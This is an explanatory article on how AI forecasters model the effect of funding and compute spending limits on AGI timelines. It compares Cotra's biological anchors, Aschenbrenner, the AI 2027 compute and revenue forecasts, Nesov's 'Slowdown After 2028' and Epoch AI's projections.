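# How AI-risk forecasters model funding limits on compute scaling and AGI timelines

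## Why money matters to forecasts of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work. Forecasts of when it will arrive are called timelines, and they are usually probability distributions over years rather than single dates. Many people who publish timelines worry that advanced AI could go catastrophically wrong, and they want to know how long there is to prepare. Since about 2020, their quantitative forecasts have relied heavily on one measurable input, the computing power used to train, test and run AI models (compute).

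Compute for training AI is expensive, and its cost has been rising fast. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, estimates in *Slowdown After 2028* that the largest AI training systems cost $4-5bn in 2024, and that one planned for 2026 would cost $22-28bn. Spending is not guaranteed to keep rising fivefold every two years, and forecasters disagree about who will fund it and for how long. In the scenario *AI 2027*, revenue grows as AI becomes more capable, while Nesov expects funding to level off around the end of the decade unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success.

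### From revenue to AGI

Customers pay AI companies to use their models, and investors add money in the hope of future customers. The companies spend much of this money on compute, which they use to serve customers, train new models, and run the experiments through which researchers find better training methods. Bigger training runs and more experiments tend to produce more capable AI, which raises the chance that AGI arrives in a given year.

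The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI did in 2022, took a total of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. A training system is the chips, networking, buildings and power that one company can use together to train a model.

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving during each tenfold increase in training compute. If compute grows 3.5x a year, a tenfold increase takes a little under two years, so the forecaster should put roughly 5% on each year. If compute grows only 1.4x a year, the same belief gives about 1.5% a year. The difference comes entirely from the budget, since the forecaster's view of how hard AGI is hasn't changed.

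Algorithmic progress complicates these forecasts because better algorithms get more ability from the same number of operations. Forecasters often combine compute and algorithmic progress into "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for that gain. If budgets stopped growing, researchers would presumably keep having ideas but would have less additional compute to test them on, so estimates of the delay from a funding slowdown vary.

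*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the group behind AI 2027, the AI Futures Project, describes a way to forecast AGI by extrapolating revenue. If the leading AI companies' revenue of about $20bn keeps growing 4.1x a year, it will reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The group gives this method some weight but admits there is something silly about it, since every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually leveled off. It is also unclear what level of revenue would indicate AGI.

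### The growth identity

Price-performance is how much compute a dollar buys. With growth written as a yearly multiple, the relation between money and compute is:

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

If spending grows 2.5x a year and price-performance grows 1.4x, compute grows 3.5x a year and takes 1.8 years to increase tenfold (log 10 / log 3.5). If spending stays flat, compute grows only 1.4x a year, and the same increase takes 6.8 years.

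| Yearly growth in spending | Yearly growth in compute | Years to a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 3.5x | 1.8 |
| 1.5x | 2.1x | 3.1 |
| 1.1x | 1.54x | 5.3 |
| 1.0x (flat) | 1.4x | 6.8 |
| 0.8x (falling) | 1.12x | 20 |

On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for nearly three quarters of the growth in the top row. A forecaster who extends the recent trend in compute is therefore, knowingly or not, also forecasting how much companies will spend.

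The 2.5x and 1.4x are round numbers close to Nesov's estimates. He estimates that the compute of a leading training system grows 3.55x a year between 2022 and 2026, that its cost grows 2.35x a year, and that price-performance improves about 1.4x a year. Multiplying 2.35 by 1.4 gives 3.3 rather than 3.55 because Nesov calculates the cost trend only from 2024 to 2026. Over those two years compute rises about elevenfold, or 3.3x a year, which matches the product.

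When spending stops rising, growth in a company's total stock of chips slows more gradually than growth in its new purchases. If purchases have been growing 3.5x a year and spending then goes flat, the stock still doubles in the following year, because that year's purchases are as large as everything the company already owns. Growth in the stock drops to about 1.7x in the second year and 1.6x in the third, then approaches 1.4x. Growth in the largest single training system slows without this delay, because a company buys such a system more or less at once.

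Chip supply also limits compute growth. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* bases its projection on chip production rather than budgets. It projects that chips will improve 1.35x a year and production will grow 1.65x a year, so the world's stock of AI compute will grow about 2.25x a year through 2027. One company's compute can grow faster than that for a while if it takes a larger share of the world's chips. But if everyone's budget grows faster than chip production, prices rise and price-performance suffers, so spending and price-performance, the two factors in the identity, are not really independent.

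### What a gigawatt costs

The industry sizes AI data centers by the electricity they draw, and a gigawatt (GW) is about what a large nuclear reactor produces. In *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)*, Nesov estimates that one gigawatt of capacity requires $10-15bn for buildings, cooling and power equipment and $30-35bn for servers, networking and labor, assuming Nvidia chips, for a total of $40-50bn. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports estimates of about $35bn from the broker Bernstein and $50-60bn from Nvidia. Bernstein explains the gap by saying that Nvidia probably has later, more expensive generations of chips in mind.

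Using a gigawatt of data center capacity for a year costs far less than building it. Nesov gives the chips and servers a useful life of about five years, so they cost $6-7bn a year. The buildings and power equipment last 10 to 15 years and cost $1-2bn a year. Electricity and maintenance add $2-2.5bn, bringing the total to $9-11bn a year. To make a profit, a cloud provider would charge perhaps $60bn over a five-year contract, or $12bn a year.

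News reports mix these figures. By Nesov's count, the same gigawatt could appear as $10bn (the buildings, or one year of use), $30bn (the hardware), $45bn (the whole site) or $60bn (the contract). A $27bn data center might hold 2 GW and a $300bn contract might cover 5 GW, a 2.5-fold difference in capacity even though the dollar figures differ elevenfold.

A company that spent $100bn of yearly revenue entirely on compute could buy 2 GW of data centers a year or rent a little over 8 GW, which would have cost someone else more than $400bn to build. No company spends all its revenue on compute, but if 70% went to compute and half of that compute served customers, about 3 GW would be left for training and experiments. By Nesov's figures, a 2026 system of about 1 GW can train a model with 4 × 10^27 FLOP in three and a half months. Three such systems working together could train a model with about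 600 times the compute of GPT-4 in the same time.

That assumes a calm market. *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, forecasts that SpaceX will charge $30-50m per megawatt a year for data centers it can deliver within three to five months. At $30-50bn per gigawatt a year, $100bn rents only 2 to 3 GW for a year. Customers in a hurry evidently pay several times the cost of wear on the equipment.

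OpenAI's accounts fit the lower figures better. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI had 1.9 GW of capacity in 2025 and expected to spend $50bn on compute in 2026, triple the year before. That implies about $17bn for 2025, or just under $9bn per gigawatt. Capacity grew during the year, so a full gigawatt-year cost more than that. OpenAI internally forecast "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity in 2027. If that means 12 GW, it would cost $144bn a year at Nesov's rate.

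AI companies usually quote annualized revenue, which is the revenue of a recent month or quarter scaled up to a full year. For a company whose sales triple every year, annualized revenue in December is about 1.6 times what it took in over the calendar year. The figure therefore overstates the revenue the company had to pay that year's bills, though it's a reasonable guide to what it can pay the following year.

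### Spending ahead of revenue

Spending on AI compute has run well ahead of revenue. *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site, puts the capital spending (money for lasting assets such as data centers) behind OpenAI and Anthropic at about $100bn a year in 2025, against about $20bn of combined revenue. This may be less reckless than the five-to-one ratio suggests, because $100bn builds about 2 GW of capacity, which costs $24bn a year to rent, and the two companies' revenue had been tripling every year. If it tripled once more by the time the capacity was built, it would reach about $60bn, more than twice the rent.

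Amazon and Microsoft did most of this capital spending, rather than OpenAI or Anthropic themselves. Large technology companies can pay for data centers out of the profits of their other businesses, and AI developers inside such companies, like Google's, have the same support. But that support has limits. Alphabet, Google's parent, recently spent more cash than it brought in for the first time since its stock market listing in 2004, as Blockworks' *Friday Charts* notes. Its share price had barely changed that year, even though its quarterly earnings were up 30%. Shareholders had been harsher on Microsoft and Oracle.

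Equity gives an AI company more time to produce a return than other sources of funding do, because investors who buy shares set no repayment date. Their funding continues as long as they expect later profits to justify it, so it could last for years or stop after a bad quarter.

A data center developer can borrow against buildings and repay over 10 to 15 years, but whoever buys the chips needs the money back in about five, before the chips go out of date. Lenders therefore want to see a five-year contract with an AI company, whose ability to honor it depends on its future revenue. The parties can limit the risk by building in stages. In Nesov's example, a $300bn contract for 5 GW might start with 2 GW at about $25bn a year, and the rest would follow only if the AI company keeps growing. Suppliers also lend. SemiAnalysis, for example, expects Nvidia to help finance SpaceX's purchases of Nvidia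 chips.

At the growth rates of the mid-2020s, investors and lenders can postpone a funding limit (the point at which revenue and investors no longer support further growth in compute spending) by perhaps two or three years, but they can't remove it unless revenue catches up. For example, a company with $40bn of revenue and a $50bn compute bill has a shortfall of $10bn. If the bill keeps growing 2.5x a year while revenue growth slows to 1.5x, the shortfall is $65bn after one year, over $220bn after two and about $650bn after three. Outside money can plausibly cover the $65bn, and the $220bn if investors are very confident, but it can't cover $650bn for several companies at once.

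### How earlier forecasts handled the money

The best-known forecast of this type is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, which Ajeya Cotra (2020) wrote while working at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. TAI is transformative AI, which Cotra defined as AI that makes the economy grow ten times faster. The report uses comparisons with the human brain and with evolution to estimate how much compute it would take to train such a system, then estimates when someone could afford it. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview with Daniel Filan (2021), Cotra explicitly said that the forecast uses the date when the training compute becomes affordable as a proxy for the date when transformative AI arrives.

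Cotra modeled spending on the most expensive training run as a fixed path. It would rise from a few million dollars in 2020 to $1bn in 2025, then double every two years until about 2040. Cotra reasoned that the big technology companies each held around $100bn in cash and could borrow several hundred billion more. After about 2040, spending would stay at 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, which would grow 3% a year. Cotra based this cap on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program, which suggested that a government might spend 0.75% of GDP a year for about four years. Cotra raised this to 1% for five years, or 5% of one year's GDP in total, and assumed that the final training run would take a fifth of that total.

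If spending had kept doubling every two years, it would have reached the cap in about 2042. The report's median date for an affordable transformative model was 2052. So in Cotra's middle case, spending stopped growing quickly about a decade before a transformative model became affordable, and the remaining progress had to come from cheaper compute and better algorithms.

*Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, an early critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, called Cotra's spending figure of $1bn in 2025 too high and objected to treating a clear incentive to build a transformative model as the typical case rather than the upper bound. But in 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* found Cotra "pretty close" on both spending and compute prices. Cotra's large error was expecting algorithmic efficiency to improve about 1.3x a year, when the later estimate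 was 3x. That error is a reason not to give money too much of the credit for AI progress. Still, the years since 2020 have tested only the steep early part of Cotra's spending curve, so they provide little evidence about the cap.

In *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) uses the idea of a spending cap to argue for short timelines. He holds that forecasters should spread their probability evenly over tenfold increases in effective compute, not over calendar years, and that the 2020s would get through those increases unusually fast. Companies were spending a rapidly growing share of GDP on their largest training runs, and chip designers were making one-time gains, such as moving from general-purpose to specialized processors and from long number formats to short ones. With training runs near a trillion dollars by the end of the decade, there would be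 little room left to increase that share, and spending might then grow only as fast as the economy, about 2% a year. Aschenbrenner summarizes this argument as "this decade or bust".

If spending growth slows to 1.02x a year and price-performance grows 1.4x, compute grows 1.43x a year, and a tenfold increase takes about six and a half years instead of 1.8. A forecaster who follows Aschenbrenner's rule should put the most likely year for AGI in the late 2020s and cut the yearly probability by a factor of three or four after that. The slogan's "bust" overstates this drop, since much of the probability, and even the median, can still fall in the slow decades. The argument also assumes that AI won't have earned enough by then to justify spending more than a trillion dollars. AI that falls short of AGI but replaces a lot of office work might earn that much.

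Cotra and Aschenbrenner both chose a spending path first and then worked out its consequences. *GATE* (2025), a model of the whole economy by the research group Epoch AI, instead calculates the spending path from technical assumptions that users set, including adjustment costs that make it expensive to build capacity too quickly. In the model, investment buys compute and research. Compute automates a growing share of work tasks, which raises output, and the additional output makes more investment both affordable and attractive. With the model's median settings, AGI arrives in 2034, according to the AI Futures Project.

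The investor in *GATE*, however, is an imaginary social planner who chooses saving and investment to maximize the present value of everyone's consumption. In the basic version, the planner has perfect foresight, so it spends heavily years before automation pays off. Epoch AI chose this approach to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI markets work, and it offers two optional corrections. One makes the planner uncertain how much compute automation will require, which Epoch AI expects to lower investment. The other makes the planner undervalue research whose benefits spread to everyone. Neither correction accounts for companies having to meet payroll or lenders wanting chips paid off in five years. *GATE* therefore estimates how much investment in AI would be worth making, which may be far more than OpenAI or Anthropic can raise.

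## AI 2027: revenue that grows with the AI's abilities

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) approaches the funding question through the finances of a single company. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that leads the AI industry, fully automates its own coding in early 2027 and has superintelligent AI by the end of that year. (At publication, the authors considered 2027 the most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later.) Romeo Dean, one of the coauthors, wrote the *Compute Forecast*, a supplement on how much compute OpenBrain would have and whether it could pay for it.

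### From chip factories to a budget

Dean starts with chip supply, which lets the world's AI compute grow about 2.25x a year. Chip production itself grows only 1.65x a year because it is limited by advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, and by the supply of high-bandwidth memory. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC planned to expand packaging by 1.6x a year, and SK Hynix, the largest memory supplier, expected demand to grow at the same rate. Dean thinks packaging and memory production will both grow faster than that, at 2x a year, then divides by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make.

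The earlier step of making the processors isn't a constraint at first, since AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's relevant production lines in 2023. Dean expects it to become one after 2027 and to slow growth in chip production from 1.65x to about 1.25x a year. This expected slowdown falls just past the forecast's horizon and comes from manufacturing limits rather than a lack of money.

OpenBrain's compute grows faster than the world's because its share rises from about 5% at the end of 2024 to as much as 20% at the end of 2027. The share grows roughly 1.5x a year and the world's AI compute grows 2.25x, so OpenBrain's compute grows about 3.4x a year. About a third of this growth (on a logarithmic scale) comes from the rising share, which can't go on for long, because three more years at the same rate would give OpenBrain two thirds of the world's AI compute.

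Dean turns to money only at this point, dividing 3.4x growth in compute by 1.4x growth in price-performance to get spending growth of about 2.4x a year. This uses the growth identity in reverse. OpenBrain's budget is whatever its chips cost, and the calculation has no step at which an investor or lender could refuse to provide the money. Dean then compares that cost with a separate projection of revenue.

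| Year | Revenue | Compute cost | Revenue minus compute cost | Compute cost in Dean's usage table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $4bn | $6bn | −$2bn | $5.4bn |
| 2025 | $14bn | $16bn | −$2bn | $12.5bn |
| 2026 | $45bn | $40bn | +$5bn | $30bn |
| 2027 | $140bn | $100bn | +$40bn | $120bn |

Revenue passes compute cost in 2026, and the shortfalls before then add up to only $4bn, so OpenBrain never reaches a funding limit. The last column comes from another table in the same document, which divides OpenBrain's compute by purpose and puts the cost for 2027 at $120bn, split by quarter into $20bn, $25bn, $30bn and $45bn. OpenBrain can still pay this, but with less to spare. If revenue grows smoothly, about $51bn of the year's $140bn arrives in the fourth quarter, which leaves $6bn after compute for salaries and everything else.

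OpenBrain's yearly costs also don't show the capital spending. Dean expects OpenBrain to start building its own data centers in late 2026 and to spend about $90bn on them, twice its combined surplus for 2026 and 2027. Other companies build the rest of the data centers it uses. Dean projects that worldwide spending on AI data centers will rise from $400bn in 2025 to $1tn in 2027, and assumes cloud companies will pay because demand from AI developers stays strong. A funding limit could therefore stop cloud companies from building while OpenBrain's own accounts still looked healthy.

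The usage table also implies that OpenBrain keeps its prices up while the cost of compute falls by about half, which would be hard to do against strong competitors. By Dean's estimate, OpenAI used about a third of its compute to serve customers in 2024, at a cost of $1.8bn, and earned $4bn, or $2.20 per dollar of that compute. By late 2027 OpenBrain uses only 13% of its compute for customers, because research and generating training data take up most of the rest. Over all of 2027 it spends about $20bn on serving customers and earns $140bn, or $7 per dollar.

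### Where $100bn would come from

The forecasting company FutureSearch, which wrote parts of AI 2027, broke down the revenue in *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027*. It starts from the target of $100bn of annualized revenue by mid-2027 and works out which products could plausibly add up to that amount.

| Source of revenue | 2025 | Mid-2027 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer subscriptions | $3.8bn | $14.5bn | 3.8x |
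| Enterprise tools that assist workers | $2.3bn | $17.4bn | 7.6x |
| Agents that do whole jobs or large parts of them | $0.5bn | $62.6bn | 125x |
| Total | $6.6bn | $94.5bn | 14.3x |

Two thirds of the total comes from agents, a business that barely existed in 2025. FutureSearch expected customers to hire them as assistants, customer service staff, analysts, software engineers and researchers, and to pay a good fraction of a human salary. Without agents, revenue would reach only about $32bn. FutureSearch also argued from a historical trend. The time the fastest-growing companies need to reach $100bn has been falling by about 40% per decade, and OpenAI would break the record by roughly the margin this trend predicts.

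This is a feasibility study, not really a forecast. FutureSearch says its critical assumption is that AI keeps improving at recent rates until agents can reliably do complex office work.

### Objections, and Dean's reply

Dean based the revenue trend on two data points, OpenAI's $1bn in 2023 and about $4bn in 2024, and assumed that growth would slow only gradually. Two points are too few to tell lasting exponential growth from an initial rush of customers to a new product.

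The critique *Comments on "AI 2027"* calls the $140bn revenue forecast for 2027 implausible because OpenAI's own forecast didn't pass $125bn until 2029. It also points out that FutureSearch estimated that OpenAI had 27 million paying subscribers in April 2025, when the real number was 20 million. It argues that FutureSearch tacitly assumes OpenAI will have a near-monopoly on agents. OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months, but large companies often take longer than that to agree to a big software purchase.

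Dean replied that $140bn was not meant as a median forecast. AI 2027 describes a path on the faster side of what its authors expected, and $140bn might be conservative for a company with agents as good as OpenBrain's. Dean added that OpenBrain stands for whichever company is ahead, whether OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or xAI, so OpenAI's forecast isn't the right comparison. The critic answered that the number looked too high even if AI had the capabilities in the scenario, because businesses adopt new technology slowly.

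The critic's larger worry was that investors might not keep funding the growth in research spending. If one company's research spending kept growing at the recent 2.6x a year, it would reach $183bn in 2028, more than the $155bn that venture capitalists worldwide put into enterprise software in 2024. The critic argued that investors ultimately want profit, so they wouldn't give OpenAI more money for getting close to AGI if it still wasn't profitable. On this view, if superhuman coding doesn't arrive by about 2027, it might not arrive until the mid-2030s or later. One of AI 2027's authors doubted that the drop-off would be so steep, since AI that was close to AGI in 2027 would raise revenue and keep some investment coming.

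### Whether the argument is circular

One could object that Dean's reply is circular. Revenue of $140bn requires very capable agents, the agents require compute, and OpenBrain buys the compute with its revenue.

This loop makes sense as a description of a business, because each step comes later than the one before. Revenue and investment in 2025 pay for the model that OpenBrain finishes training in early 2026, which then earns most of that year's revenue and pays for its successor. But a slower path is just as consistent. Weaker agents would earn less, OpenBrain would buy less compute, and the next agents would be weaker too. The fast path is therefore not more likely just because it can pay for itself. Dean also doesn't model the loop. Compute comes from chip supply, capability from a separate timelines forecast, and revenue from a trend, so a bad year for sales would change nothing else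 in the scenario.

OpenBrain's compute grows 3.4x a year, or tenfold in a little under two years. Its compute cost grows 2.5x a year, or 5.6x over the same period. As long as revenue grows at least 5.6x for each tenfold increase in compute, OpenBrain doesn't become more dependent on outside money. Dean's table has revenue growing about 9x over that period, so revenue could grow somewhat more slowly than the table shows without increasing that dependence.

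If revenue only doubled each year after 2025, OpenBrain would fall $12bn short of its compute costs in 2026 and $44bn short in 2027. Investors have already covered a gap of about that size. OpenAI expects to burn $45bn in 2026, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*. AI 2027's dates therefore depend less on its revenue forecast than the critics supposed. If the same trends continued, the gap would reach $138bn in 2028, so revenue matters much more if AGI takes a few years longer than the scenario allows.

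### How the revenue predictions have done

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) notes that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20bn by the end of 2025, slightly above the scenario's $18bn. However, OpenAI reached a $500bn valuation about four months later than the scenario predicted.

| | AI 2027 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18bn | About $20bn (OpenAI) |
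| Leading company's annualized revenue, end of 2026 | $55bn | $81bn (Anthropic), about $50bn (OpenAI) |
| First $500bn valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's valuation, 2026 | $2.5tn | About $2.2tn (Anthropic) |

Over the same period, overall AI progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, by the project's quantitative measures. Real AI companies therefore matched OpenBrain's revenue with less capable AI, which is evidence against the critic's view that capability turns into revenue slowly.

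Revenue grew very quickly in 2026 until late in the year. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9bn at the end of 2025 to a reported $65bn at the end of July (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*) and to $81bn by November (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*). OpenAI's rose from over $40bn in August to about $50bn, but by the end of November it had reportedly been flat for two months and was about 20% below the company's internal target. Forlini attributes the stall partly to the poor reception of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2.

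The two companies' figures aren't directly comparable. When a customer buys access through a cloud platform, OpenAI counts only the share it receives, while Anthropic counts the full price, so Anthropic's lead is smaller than it looks. OpenAI's figure is also partly a projection, because it adds current subscriptions to an estimate of how much customers will use its products over a year (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*).

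Quarterly revenue is a firmer measure. Anthropic took in $16.95bn in the third quarter, more than twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). A rough sum of the quarters suggests about $50bn for calendar 2026, compared with Dean's figure of $45bn for OpenBrain. But Anthropic also returned to an operating loss, according to Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

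FutureSearch was right that agents would drive the growth. You and Bye suggest that coding agents crossed a threshold of usefulness around the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Annualized revenue from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, grew from over $500m in September 2025 to over $2.5bn by April 2026, when Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead published their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. But FutureSearch had ruled out direct access to models, for which customers pay by the amount of text processed, as a major source of growth, and most of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage charges of this kind.

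The critic was right that no company would have a near-monopoly. The AI Futures Project estimated that the leading company was zero to two months ahead, not three to nine. This had little effect on revenue, because the market was big enough for two companies to approach or pass OpenBrain's sales.

The critic has so far been too pessimistic about fundraising. He or she predicted that OpenAI would never again raise as much as it had by spring 2025, but a person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it now has $130bn on its balance sheet. Anthropic raised $81bn when it went public in November (coincidentally the same as its annualized revenue). Still, OpenAI has been struggling to complete a $20bn funding round even after lowering its asking valuation, so slower sales do seem to deter investors quickly.

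### Revenue as a gauge of capability

The AI Futures Project has also used revenue as a sign of how capable AI is. In the December 2025 *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that revenue growth of 4x or more in 2026 would be evidence for shorter timelines, and 2x or less for longer ones. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew from $30bn to about $131bn by late November, or 4.4x. Most of this growth came by August, when revenue had already reached $105bn, and the rate since then has been only about 2x a year. A few months of data from two companies is weak evidence, but 2x is below Dean's 2.5x growth rate for compute costs.

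If the same update's extrapolation restarts from $131bn in late 2026, it still reaches $100tn in 2031 at the original growth rate of 4.1x a year. At 3x a year it reaches $100tn at the end of 2032, and at 2x in 2036. The date depends almost entirely on the growth rate, which has varied by more than this range within a single year.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) used a more careful method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They compared the leading company's annualized revenue with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one score, and found that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index. They then guessed how much the leading company would be earning when the Automated Coder (AI that can do all of a leading AI company's coding) arrives, converted that revenue into an index score, and used their model of AI progress to estimate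 when AI would reach that score.

The index was rising about 15 points a year, which implies tenfold annual revenue growth. If slower data center construction halved the index's rise, revenue would grow only 3.2x a year. The new model can therefore represent a slowdown in both capability and sales growth, which Dean's table couldn't. But the compute budget is still a separate input that doesn't depend on revenue.

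Lifland and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. The fit ignores changes in profit margins and in how much compute serves customers, both of which affect revenue without any change in capability. The relationship may not be exponential. The revenue that would mark the Automated Coder is a guess, and time horizons (the length of task that an AI can complete) measure coding ability more directly than revenue does. They also expected Anthropic's tenfold yearly growth to slow soon, so they used 5x to 7x. They give revenue less weight than their preferred measure, how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo was somewhat reassured that all three methods gave roughly the same date, though the group concedes that it may have unconsciously chosen parameters that fit its existing views.

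Another problem with using Anthropic's growth as a gauge is that some of it came at OpenAI's expense. You and Bye therefore combine the two companies' revenue and find that it grew 3.1x in 2024 and 4.7x in 2025, well short of tenfold.

Even the lowered rate proved too high over the next three months. Growth of 5x to 7x a year from $65bn at the end of July would have brought Anthropic to about $97-106bn by the end of October, but it reported $81bn in November. Yet that same month the group shortened its timelines a lot. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. None of the methods they list uses revenue, and their main evidence is an estimate by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate.

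METR's estimate may be too high, but it needn't conflict with the revenue signal. Revenue depends on the models customers can buy and how much compute is left to serve them, while METR was estimating the pace of progress inside Anthropic. Dean's OpenBrain also moves compute from customers to research as its AI improves. A company doing the same could have disappointing sales while its research sped up, as long as someone kept paying for the compute.

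## Vladimir Nesov: a slowdown when funding stops growing

Nesov published *Slowdown After 2028* in May 2025, about a month after AI 2027. Dean worked out what OpenBrain's chips would cost and then checked that revenue could cover them. Nesov instead starts with the cost of a single training system and estimates that it can keep rising only until about 2029, unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then.

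### The calculation

Nesov estimates the speed and cost of leading training systems from the chips they contain, then extends the trend.

| Year | Chips | FLOP per second | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 Nvidia A100 | 7.2 × 10^18 | (no estimate) |
| 2024 | 100,000 Nvidia H100 | 10^20 | $4-5bn |
| 2026 | 400,000-500,000 Nvidia Blackwell | 1.1 × 10^21 | $22-28bn |
| 2028, on trend | | 1.5 × 10^22 | $140bn |
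| 2030, on trend | | | $770bn |

Speed grows about 160x from 2022 to 2026 (3.55x a year). The last two costs assume that the 2.35x yearly growth continues. Nesov considers $140bn for one system in 2028 borderline plausible, but he says the $770bn system of 2030 "probably can't actually happen" unless AI gets much more capable first.

If a company builds the $140bn system, the leading system will be about 2,000 times faster than the one six years earlier. If spending then stays flat, speed will grow only with price-performance, which improves 1.4x a year, so another 2,000x gain will take about 22 years (log 2,000 / log 1.4), until 2050.

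Nesov describes 1.4x growth as 3.7 times slower than 3.55x growth. The 3.7 is the ratio of the two numbers' logarithms, and it means compute takes 3.7 times as long to grow by the same factor at the slower rate. The ratio of the numbers themselves is only 2.5. Comparing logarithms is right if each tenfold increase in compute improves AI by a similar amount, as forecasters usually assume.

AI progress would slow along with compute only if two other things are true. Nesov expected AI companies to run short of natural text by about 2028, so that more compute would help less than before. Nesov also suspected that reasoning training, which rewards a model for answers that a computer can check, mostly brings out abilities the model already has. If this training creates new abilities instead, AI companies might succeed commercially, or build AGI, before the money runs out.

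### How steep the slowdown would be

Dean replied to the post with a calculation based on chip supply, like the one in the *Compute Forecast*. Until 2027 it gives growth of about 3.4x a year, close to Nesov's 3.55x. After the slowdown, the share of the world's chips that one training run uses stops rising. Chip production grows 1.3x a year and performance per unit of chip area grows 1.2x, which together give 1.56x. Growth is then 2.8 times slower than the earlier trend rather than 3.7 times, and the second 2,000x increase takes 17 years instead of 22.

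Dean thought part of the gap came from chip makers' profit margins, which Nesov had implicitly held fixed. If spending stopped growing, competition would presumably force Nvidia to cut its prices, and a flat budget would buy more chips. Nesov answered that this can happen only once. Even if margins made up 60% of a training system's cost and fell to zero, that would save 2.8 years out of 22. If prices fell before 2029, the extra compute would arrive during the period of fast growth and make the later slowdown look sharper. In a later comment, Nesov put Nvidia's margin at only about 25% of a data center's cost, and removing all of it would save less than a year.

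Dean also asked whether flat spending was too pessimistic, since the economy would keep growing. Nesov accepted this and used the dot-com bubble to estimate how much spending might grow. The largest projects of that era, by telecom companies such as Global Crossing, cost $19-26bn in 2025 dollars. Twenty-five years later, the biggest technology companies could afford about $80bn of capital spending a year, three to four times as much. By analogy, the richest AI companies of 2050 might spend $420bn a year, three times $140bn. If they put two years' spending into one training system, it would cost $840bn, six times as much as the 2028 system. That would bring the second 2,000x increase forward by five years, to 2045.

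Nesov's 1.1x growth in spending times 1.4x in price-performance gives about the same rate as Dean's 1.56x. But Nesov expected spending to grow unevenly, with "wailing and gnashing of teeth" in the early 2030s and then faster growth from a lower base. A company that halves its budget needs two years of price-performance gains to get back to the compute it had. Nesov didn't particularly expect this future, in which neither reasoning training nor anything else transforms AI before 2045, but couldn't confidently rule it out.

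Another commenter thought even 1.4x was optimistic, because chip progress depends on growing research spending, which AI chips increasingly fund. If spending on AI chips went flat, hardware progress might nearly stop. Nesov replied that 1.4x was a long-run trend to adjust from, not a confident prediction, and that chip research takes years to produce results, so spending from the 2020s could still be improving chips in the 2030s. Nesov agreed that the slowdown would be worse if price-performance did stall. With price-performance growing 1.2x a year and spending 1.1x, the second 2,000x would take about 27 years.

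### Where the money would run out

The weakest step in the argument is the judgment that funding runs out somewhere between $140bn and $770bn. Asked what revenue would justify such investments, Nesov pointed to the size of the market. Today's technology giants show that a company can earn on the order of $100bn a year from something mildly useful to everyone in the world. If AI doesn't get much better, a leading AI company might earn about that much, which could support a $200bn project every two years, with $140bn for computing hardware and $60bn for buildings and power. If AI gets much better, the relevant market becomes a portion of the world's wages, which add up to tens of trillions of dollars a year.

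These two anchors differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and most of the interesting possibilities lie between them. A commenter objected that nobody can estimate the size of such a market in advance, but investors can see what the last round of spending earned before they pay for the next. On this view, a forecast of AI investment should start with a forecast of AI revenue.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025), which Google DeepMind commissioned, argues for continued growth along these lines. AI developers' revenue had been growing 2-3x a year, and at that rate it would reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. Developers could therefore invest step by step, with evidence at each stage that the last investment had paid off. Companies' spending plans were already consistent with scaling until 2028. Epoch AI thought the trend could break if AI progress stalled, because investors might then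 prefer making money from existing models to paying for larger training runs. A recession, a war or new regulation could also break it.

Epoch AI and Nesov disagree less about money than their conclusions suggest. Epoch AI expects the largest training systems of 2030 to cost about $200bn, 1.4 times what Nesov considered borderline for 2028. Its estimate comes from a slower trend than Nesov's, with hardware costs rising 1.9x a year instead of 2.35x. Starting from Nesov's $4-5bn in 2024, Epoch AI's rate gives about $210bn in 2030, while Nesov's gives $770bn. A forecaster can therefore accept Epoch AI's case for 2030 and still agree with Nesov that a $770bn system is unaffordable.

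### Capital spending in 2026

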